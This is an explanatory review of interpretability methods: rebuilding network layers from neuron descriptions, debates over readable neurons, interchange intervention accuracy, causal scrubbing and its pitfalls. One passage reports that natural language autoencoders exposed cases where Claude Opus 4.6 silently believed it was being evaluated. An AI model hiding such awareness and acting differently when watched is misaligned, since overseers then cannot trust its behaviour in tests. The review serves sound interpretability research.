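*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the rebuild. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder on one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder is a wider network that reproduces the MLP's output while using only 32 of its 32,768 units at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each unit. Another model, Llama 3 8B, then read each description along with a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be on the passage's last token. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token.

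The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to its level 25% of the way through training. Predicting all the units from their descriptions raised the loss further, to its level 10% to 15% of the way through. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss about as much, so using the descriptions was hardly better than removing the MLP.

These results include a correction for Llama's ratings, which were much too high. Without it, Pythia performed almost as if it had never been trained. A better-matched correction beat the zero baseline. Paulo and Belrose expect that a larger sample would do the same, but testing 10,000 passages already required 327 million predictions.

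Most of the errors were false alarms. If Llama correctly classified 99% of inactive units, it would still turn on over 300 units per token by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. The actual figure was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 mistakes per token. A description used to rebuild a network therefore has to specify very precisely when a component should stay inactive, which a one-sentence summary of the component's strongest activations does not do.

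The errors did appear as lost performance, as Barnes predicted. But the experiment tested only one layer, so how well several rebuilt layers would work together remains untested. A general language model interpreted the descriptions, and nobody trained small models on human labels or distilled the result.

Training can also make descriptions more useful for reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The texts became more informative during training, and helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, each text describes the model's state at one moment, while rebuilding a component requires knowing how it will behave on every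 input. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction without directly requiring the text to be true or readable.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Descriptions of neurons could be poor because of the tools that produce them or because of the neurons themselves. For years, many researchers blamed the neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. So they studied learned features instead, like those of sparse autoencoders. Opinion of neurons began to change in January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) found that a model's computation could be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

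In October, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In the 2023 project with Bills, which Cammarata had started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

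Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that extend their role step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier, with an improved architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of those in the improved version.

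The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, as Cammarata acknowledges. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked on the audit with Huang, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

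*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 10 November 2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

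This is a large improvement on Paulo and Belrose's result, although the two are not directly comparable. The 73% concerns strong activations of individual neurons, while Paulo and Belrose replaced a whole layer at once. There could also be many false alarms despite the 95%. If a description wrongly predicted a response to 5% of random passages, and the neuron responded to one in 1,000, there would be about 50 false alarms for every correctly predicted response.

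The number of neurons that matter is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Rebuilding the largest one neuron by neuron would therefore require hundreds of thousands of accurate descriptions to work together on every token. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, they had left an always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert raises the proportion kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

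A description of when a neuron activates can also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that pushes a model toward the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about the password cracker John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description did not mention John, so someone editing that description would not know how the edit would change the model's answers. More generally, though, their results support Cammarata. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

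On 14 November, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replied to Goodfire that these findings depend on which texts the researchers use. Neurons that look simple on ordinary documents may behave differently on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The reply proposes tests on such texts but reports no results.

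Gaps of this kind can help or harm a rebuilt network. If the descriptions leave out a harmful response to an unusual prompt, the new parts should lack it too, which is the advantage Barnes hoped for. But they would also lack any undescribed response that made the original network refuse a dangerous request, and a test on ordinary documents would not show the loss.

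## Measuring agreement between network and description

Researchers measure how well a network agrees with its description separately from how well it performs a task, because a network can perform well without following the description. The most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### What a single IIA figure hides

Suppose a network reads two digits and should answer yes if the first is even and the second is 8 or 9. The high-level model has a variable V for "the first digit is even". The network is right on all 100 inputs, but the researcher has paired V with a unit that has no effect on the output. Swapping that unit never changes the network's answer. The 100 inputs make 10,000 ordered pairs of base and source:

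| Base and source | Share of pairs | Answer the high-level model gives after the swap | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base's second digit is 0 to 7 | 80% | Still no | Right |
| The base's second digit is 8 or 9, and the first digits are both even or both odd | 10% | Same as before | Right |
| The base's second digit is 8 or 9, and only one of the first digits is even | 10% | Changes | Wrong |

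The IIA is 90%, although the unit does nothing. All of the agreement comes from swaps that should not change the answer, and the network fails every swap that should change it. If the researcher drew half the pairs from the last row, as Geiger and colleagues aimed to do in their sentence task, the same unit would score 50%. An IIA figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an idle component would score on the same pairs.

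Chance agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. A network that answers at random after each swap will match a yes-or-no model half the time, but will match a model with ten possible answers only a tenth of the time.

An average also doesn't show which inputs the failures occur on. An IIA of 90% could mean that occasional swaps fail for unrelated reasons, or that the description is wrong for every input of a particular kind.

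### Finding the inputs where a description holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide the inputs into groups where a description works and a remainder where it fails:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps do not simply reflect mistakes on the task.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search.
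3. Swap activations between every pair of sampled inputs, and link two inputs if the swap gives the right result in both directions. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

One test of agreement used a GPT-2 Small network fine-tuned to evaluate a logical formula about six symbols. The formula is (P and Q) or R, where P and Q each mean that two particular symbols differ, and R means that two others match. The network was 99.7% accurate. But (P or R) and (Q or R) always gives the same answer, so accuracy could not show which formula the network computed.

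Li and colleagues started with a description that contained only the final answer. Swapping this variable at one place in layer 7 gave an IIA of about 0.78. If P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time, a component with no effect on the output would score 0.53. The component they swapped therefore had some effect, but did not fully represent the answer.

In one group of inputs, P and Q were usually not both true, so the answer usually equaled R. The feature tracked only R, so on these inputs it appeared to track the answer. By the same calculation, a feature that encoded exactly R would have an IIA of 0.81 over all inputs, close to the observed figure.

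In the other group, P and Q were both true, so the answer was always true. No swap within the group should change the answer, so the group's high IIA is not evidence for the description. The failures came from swaps between groups. Suppose P and Q are both true in the source but not in the base, and R is false in the source. The source's answer is true, but the swap copies only the false R, so the network outputs false.

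Li and colleagues then made "P and Q" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into P and Q. The result supported (P and Q) or R over the alternative formula. A middling score therefore helped them find a better description.

They also tested two larger language models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". According to the description, the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The description worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. When they selected new prompts by this rule, IIA was 90%. Selecting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%.

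One study searched Llama-3.1-8B for a feature that holds the language spoken in a city. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The high figures are weak evidence, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing. High IIA within a group is also partly a product of the search, which selects inputs that agree, so results on new inputs are a better check.

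### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests whether changing a variable has the described effect. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced another method, causal scrubbing, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It tests whether the network still works after the experimenter changes everything that, according to the description, should not matter.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and should output true if the first or the second is greater than 3. Its parts A, B and C feed into a part D, which determines the output. The hypothesis is that A represents "the first number is greater than 3", B represents the same for the second number, and D represents "A or B". C does not matter. One round of scrubbing works as follows:

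1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the correct output is true.
2. Work backwards from the output. D should be true, so draw another input for which "A or B" is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On that input, A should be true and B false. For A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is not, such as (9, 2, 5).
4. Compute A using the 6, but take the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B in the same way using the 2.
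5. Compute C on a random input.
6. Compute D from these activations, and compare the output with the correct answer for the reference input.

After many rounds, the experimenter compares the average loss with that of the original network. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not increase the loss, and 0% means that the loss rose to what it would be if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

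An interchange intervention could test the same hypothesis with (1, 2, 7) as the base and (5, 1, 0) as the source. Copying A's activation from the source to the base should change the output from false to true. This tests A's effect directly, but unlike causal scrubbing, it leaves C alone and does not separately vary the numbers that A should ignore.

Causal scrubbing is less strict about meaning, however, because it tests whether each part groups the inputs as described, but not what the groups stand for. If the description defined D as "neither number is greater than 3", D would still divide the inputs into the same two groups, so the description would pass. It would fail under IIA, because the high-level model would give the opposite answers. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that these two methods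 and a third each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

The result can also depend on how the experimenter draws the random inputs. The standard procedure uses one random input for all the unimportant parts that feed into the same node. The earlier network computes 3x + 2 by adding 3x, x + 2 and −x, and the description includes only the first part. If the other two parts share a random input, they still add up to 2 and the network passes. It fails if each gets a separate input, as it does under the strictness loss.

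Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Their hypothesis assigned roles to three attention heads. Versions that also specified what some of the heads read recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and a version that specified this for all three recovered 72%. More detailed descriptions allow more replacements, so they have more ways to fail.

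Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier in the text. A simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting the heads use more information, such as three consecutive tokens instead of one, helped raise this to 86%.

It is unclear how good such scores are. In a later comment, one of the researchers admitted not really knowing what the numbers meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with practical tasks, such as finding inputs that fool the network. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris described the negative results as the work's main contribution and a reason the group stopped interpretability research a few months later.

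Even a score of 100% would not prove that the network matches the description. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. It also takes its replacements only from the data, so there may be no second example with which to test a hypothesis about a rare combination of names.

### Testing a circuit

Researchers can test a circuit without knowing what each component computes. They check whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, whether it leaves out components that matter, and whether it includes components that do nothing.

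To test whether a circuit is enough, an experimenter can run the network on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The score g is the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one:

**Recovery = (g restored − g altered) / (g original − g altered), limited to between 0 and 1**

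Restoring three of the model's 144 attention heads gave an average recovery of 96.4%, and restoring 13, the largest circuit tested, gave 97.2%. The other ten heads seem to add little, but some could be backups that matter only when the main heads fail. Finding those requires disabling the main heads and checking which heads take over.

Leaving out a component can also make a circuit score too high. Some attention heads in this task make the model less likely to predict the correct name. They help in cases where the model's usual method would go wrong, but they only hurt performance on the test examples. A circuit without them can seem to explain all of the model's performance even though the description is incomplete.

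The type of ablation can reverse the verdict. Suppose a unit u is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The table shows what happens in two hypothetical networks:

| How the network uses u | Set u to zero or its average | Take u from another input |
|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the correct answer by the size of u and ignores the sign | The output is always 0 | Nothing changes |
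| It outputs u, but uses a copy stored elsewhere if u is 0 | Nothing changes | Half the answers are wrong |

Zeroing u makes it look essential in the network that ignores its sign, although u carries no information about the answer there. In the network with a stored copy of u, zeroing makes u look unused, although it normally determines every answer.

Redwood Research recommends ablating a component by replacing its values with those from other inputs, because the usual claim is that the component carries no relevant information, rather than that the network would work without it. Zeroing is still suitable for testing the effect of deleting the component. Reports of a circuit score therefore need to state the type of ablation. Asiaee cites Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that such scores are sensitive to this choice.

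### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Scores such as IIA usually come from a sample, so they have a margin of error. If an experimenter decides in advance to run n tests, and accepts a probability δ that the true score lies outside the margin, one standard formula is:

**Margin of error = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )**

With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. But researchers often make this margin unreliable by stopping when the score looks good or by running more tests where they expect failures.

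Asiaee adapts statistical methods that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest divides the allowed error probability, δ, among all possible sample sizes, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to size n so that the shares add up to δ. After 1,000 tests, the margin of error is 9.5 percentage points, wider than if the sample size had been fixed in advance, but the researcher can stop at any time.

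A narrower margin comes from imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the true score:

**Capital after n tests = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))**

B is the result of each test, and λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing that result. The gambler starts with capital 1. If m is the true score, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the method therefore rules out every value of m for which the gambler's capital has reached 20. The method needs fewer tests when the results vary less.

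A researcher can also test suspicious interventions more often if they give the results proportionally less weight, so that an intervention tested twice as often as planned counts half as much each time. The weighted average still estimates the original score. Mixing in enough ordinary random tests keeps any single result from having too much weight.

Asiaee tried these methods on a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer. The "description" was a smaller network with 256 units, which a person could not necessarily read. Each intervention swapped each remaining unit with probability p. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to establish an IIA of at least 90% when p = 0.1.

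| How the smaller network was made | IIA, p = 0.1 (%) | IIA, p = 0.5 (%) | Tests, simple method | Tests, betting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0 | 68.9 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4 | 55.9 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 95.4 | 52.1 | 3,549 | 249 |

The betting method needed far fewer tests, but the choice of p affected the verdict more than the choice of statistics did. With p = 0.1, even a random half of the units passed the 90% threshold, probably because swapping a few units seldom changes the answer. With p = 0.5, none of the smaller networks came close to the threshold. The measure of disagreement also affected the score at p = 0.5. In one comparison, counting mismatched answers gave 0.674, while comparing predicted probabilities gave 0.578.

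In the direct comparison, adaptive sampling, which learned from earlier failures, did not reduce the number of tests needed. To show that one network's IIA was below 70%, ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests and adaptive sampling took 118. To show that another network's IIA was at least 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and adaptive sampling took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

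These guarantees account for sampling error but don't show that the score measures the right thing. With enough tests, a researcher could certify an IIA of at least 89% for the idle unit in the two-digit example. Researchers who test many candidate circuits and report the best one need a stricter threshold, because a candidate may score well by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates.

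### Testing the measures on known systems

To test whether a measure can detect a wrong description, researchers need systems whose correct description they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 30 measures on ten such systems, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey system, a computer processor and a compiled transformer. It pairs each system with valid and invalid descriptions.

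Measures that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or stored information did not reliably separate valid from invalid descriptions. Measures based on causal abstraction did best. The researchers also proposed their own, the causal abstraction error (CAE):

**CAE = average of D( values in the high-level model, translated values in the system ), over random interventions**

D measures the difference between the two sets of values. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It can set several variables at once, even to values that no ordinary input produces. It also makes random changes to unaligned components, and these changes should have no effect.

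Six further experiments used descriptions with errors that were hard or impossible to detect from ordinary behaviour. The table shows which measures detected each error. The middle column of results shows CAE without changes to unaligned components.

| Error in the description | IIA | CAE, aligned parts only | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
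| It omits a backup route that two unaligned parts can activate | No | No | Yes |
| It gives an intermediate value as 3x instead of 2x, and a later step compensates | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has the output depend on an intermediate value that has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is wrong only for an intermediate value that never occurs naturally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It leaves out the output's dependence on an intermediate value | No | Yes | Yes |

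Only the full CAE detected all six errors, whether the researchers chose interventions on the high-level model or on the system itself. In the error with 3x, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the description has m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Swapping m between inputs gives the same output in both, so IIA misses the error, and detecting it requires comparing the values of m.

IIA's failure in the last row is surprising. There, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then 1.5m + 0.5, while the description computes the output directly as 3x + 2. If the base is x = 1 and m comes from x = 2, the system outputs 8 and the description gives 5. Ordinary IIA should count this as an error. Ordinary IIA also uses only values that occur on real inputs, so it should not have detected the error in the row above. These two results probably depend on how the benchmark implemented IIA.

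The perfect score is weaker evidence for changing unaligned components than it appears, because most of the ten systems had none for CAE to change. CAE's advantage is clearest for the systems in the first two rows, which the researchers designed around unaligned components.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong descriptions, but rare errors took more. In compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, the researchers tested a description that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This error becomes rarer as the list gets longer, so the number of tests needed grew in proportion to the list's length. It did not otherwise depend on the size of the network. In general, an error that affects one intervention in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random tests to find with 95% probability.

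### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A proof can cover cases that a sample would miss. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates this bound from the network's weights. A good explanation should give a bound that is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation to prove.

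Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 99. Without an explanation, the researcher can run the network on all 100 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Suppose instead the explanation is that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could compare the attention given to each pair of numbers, in at most 10,000 checks, and then verify that the network copies each of the 100 numbers correctly. If the network works in some other way, these checks will not establish high accuracy.

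The shorter proof must also allow for everything the explanation leaves out, such as small amounts of attention to the wrong numbers. Suppose 20 such effects can each shift a score by up to 0.1. In practice they might mostly cancel. If each shifted the score by 0.1 in a random direction, the total would typically be about 0.45. A proof that doesn't establish their directions must allow for a total of 2. Gross and colleagues found that these unexplained errors build up and are a major obstacle to short proofs.

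They did find that more understanding allowed shorter proofs, and that the gap between the guaranteed minimum accuracy and the true accuracy could measure faithfulness. However, they studied only one-layer transformers without MLPs, and could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head writes to the output. They suggest that larger networks may need arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, but these would lose some of the certainty that a proof has over a test.

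## Why a perfect score can prove little

An alignment that must pair each variable with particular units leaves the researcher few choices. A learned alignment map allows far more, and a flexible enough map can produce agreement that has little to do with how the network computes.

### Distributed alignment search

The main method for learning an alignment map is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced to find variables that run across many units. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Training then repeats these steps:

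1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the chosen layer's activations in both runs by the same matrix.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the loss.

In the AND network whose hidden values are rotated by 20 degrees, the base input (0,1) produces activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1,1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. Undoing the rotation recovers (0,1) and (1,1). Copying the first coordinate from the source turns the base into (1,1), and reapplying the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28. The network then outputs 0.08, which counts as true and matches the high-level model.

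DAS uses the same kind of loss as interchange intervention training (IIT), but the two methods train different things:

| | IIT | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The researcher fixes it | Training finds it |
| Network's weights | Training changes them | They stay frozen |
| Meaning of 100% IIA over all pairs | Swapping the chosen units has the described effects | Swapping some set of learned coordinates has the described effects |

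Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The table gives IIA in percent for three descriptions of a network with 16 units per layer. The DAS figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

| Description | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 3 | Best alignment to whole units, layer 1 |
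|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair, then compare the results | 100 | 50 | 73 |
| Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 90 | 50 | 64 |
| Store the first object, then do the rest in one step | 52 | 51 | 50 |

DAS found structure that alignments to whole units missed, and it fit some descriptions better than others. But a second experiment showed that even an IIA of 100% can mislead. The language model BERT had to judge pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to store whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. When Geiger and colleagues searched within that part, they found that it stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test could not show whether BERT had already worked out the relation by that layer.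 In the network that compares objects, the same check scored 51%, so that network seemed to store the comparison itself.

### How a map can supply a missing step

The one-step network for adding three digits shows how a map can contribute to a score. The network computes its output, t = x + y + z, without using p = x + y or q = z, so it fails the test for the two-step algorithm when S, the sum of x and y, is paired with p.

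Suppose a map re-expresses the activations as p, t − p and q, and the researcher pairs S with the first coordinate and z with the second. On the base (1, 2, 3), all three coordinates are 3. The source (4, 5, 6) has p = 9, so the swap changes the base's first coordinate to 9. Converting back to activations gives p = 9, t = 9 + 3 = 12 and q = 3. The network outputs 12, as the two-step algorithm requires, and it would pass on all one million pairs.

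The network still does not use p. The swap gives the hidden layer the activations it would have on the input (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12 because it can add. With this map, the test confirms only that the network gives correct sums.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.) discusses a circuit with the same structure. The circuit computes in one step whether two pairs are alike. It also compares the members of the first pair, but doesn't use the result of that comparison. A change of coordinates makes the circuit match the algorithm that compares each pair in turn.

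### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen in general. If a map may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. **The inputs are countable.** Someone could in principle list them all one by one, as with texts or digital images.
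2. **Every layer keeps the inputs distinct.** No two inputs produce the same activations.
3. **Every answer stays reachable.** At each layer, some set of activations would make the rest of the network give any particular answer, without a tie.
4. **The algorithm fits in the network.** There are enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
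5. **The network solves the task.**

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network reaches on real inputs or after other such interventions. These include the swaps researchers normally perform.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. It first gives each set of activations new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole set. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate paired with a variable V therefore determines V's value, and the spare coordinate still identifies the input.

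After a swap, one coordinate comes from the source and the others come from the base. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. The mixture also determines what the algorithm should output, so the map can translate it into activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

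The map carries out the algorithm here, and the network only has to turn the resulting activations into an answer. If the source and base are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the answer is right by the fifth assumption.

Some networks break the assumptions. A ReLU layer can give two inputs the same activations, and a language model may be unable to produce every word in its vocabulary. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if one ignores numerical rounding.

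### Matching networks that cannot do the task

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on pairs of objects with more powerful, non-linear maps. These were reversible neural networks, which they could make more complex by adding layers or units. IIA fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as in the original study, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. Where the variables appeared to be located had therefore depended on the choice of map.

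The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about the task, so they fail the fifth assumption and the theorem does not cover them. They could still score well because the map can control the output whenever a swap creates a new mixture of activations. The map is unable to correct a network's wrong answer only when an input is swapped with itself, and a random sample contains few such swaps.

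Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

With a non-linear map, models of every size reached 100% IIA even with random weights. After full training, the models with 31 million and 70 million weights still could not do the task. Maps could still match them to the algorithm, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may have confined these models' activations to fewer directions, which would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

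They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training started. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled argument for preferring them. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Networks can store information non-linearly. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks use the size of an activation pattern to record a symbol's position in a sequence. A linear map could miss variables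 like these, while a non-linear one could find variables that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Two papers from 2026 take opposite sides of this trade-off. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* trains functions that can locate features a linear map would miss. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence.

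### The dispute over subspace illusions

Restricting maps to rotations blocks the trick in the addition network, because no rotation of its three activations passes the test. But rotations can mislead in other networks. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, it could not beat chance in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because the wider layer contained many more random mechanisms that a rotation could isolate.

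*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) described how a swap can activate a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose a network outputs c + 2d, and a positive output means yes. Unit c is 1 or −1, and normally determines the answer. Unit a always equals c but has no effect on the output. Unit d is 0 on every ordinary input. The table shows a swap along the direction made of equal parts a and d:

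| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output, c + 2d | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The swap changes the answer to the source's, although c still has the base's value. The swap gives the right result for every pair, so IIA is 100%. A researcher would conclude that the network stores its answer in a direction made of a and d, even though neither unit affects the answer on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

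In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that a direction is not misleading just because part of it has no effect on the output. In the example, swapping along a direction made of equal parts a and c would also involve the idle unit a, but it would change the answer through c, the unit that normally determines it. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may depend on how researchers evaluate the swaps and on what they mean by a cause. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the paper they were replying to, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and critics of DAS.

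In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which both directions can be active on ordinary inputs. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions, even if the network itself doesn't, when the inputs within each group are similar enough and the groups are far enough apart. A similar proof for rotations requires stricter conditions.

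The first test used a grammatical rule that no competent model should follow. Under this rule, sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The test applied a rotation, then a linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, swapping one of the resulting coordinates strongly shifted the verb as the false rule predicts, more than it did with a rotation alone.

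The second test used a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change Llama-3.1-8B's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce such changes, but the slightly more flexible map could. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model's addition barely depended on them.

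That result alone is not conclusive, because another part of the model might have compensated for the removal. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. We would not expect this if the map had found how the model carries digits, which makes it more likely that the map had joined two unrelated directions.

They suggest looking at the positions of the inputs as well as the IIA. For the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, each prompt lay in the region that produces its usual verb. For the false rule and the carry, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output. This check can expose some maps that are misleading despite a high IIA.

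### Several algorithms for one network

A high score also doesn't always rule out other descriptions. Méloux and colleagues found that several descriptions could fit the same small network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Sometimes the descriptions are compatible. In a version of the object network with 32 units per layer, the description that compares both pairs and the one that compares only the first pair each reached 99% IIA, but the second only includes less detail. In the addition network, the two descriptions give conflicting methods. With whole units, the network matches an algorithm that finds the total in one step, and with the coordinates p, t − p and q, it also matches one that takes two steps.

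*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each high-level variable. A definition of causal abstraction has to require separately that each variable be assigned its own part of the network.

IIA compares only outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that give the same outputs under the tested swaps. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* therefore replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four option labels and specifies that the base input should take on the source input's position. On a standard benchmark, this worked about as well as training with labels from a full algorithm.

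### Which maps should count

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, because it depends on complete knowledge of the network and its activations. In their indirect object identification experiment, a map learned from sentences with one set of names had a low IIA on test sentences with different names.

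This is a good reason to test maps on new kinds of input, but it does not remove the problem. The learned maps did work on new examples that resembled the training data, the kind researchers usually use for testing.

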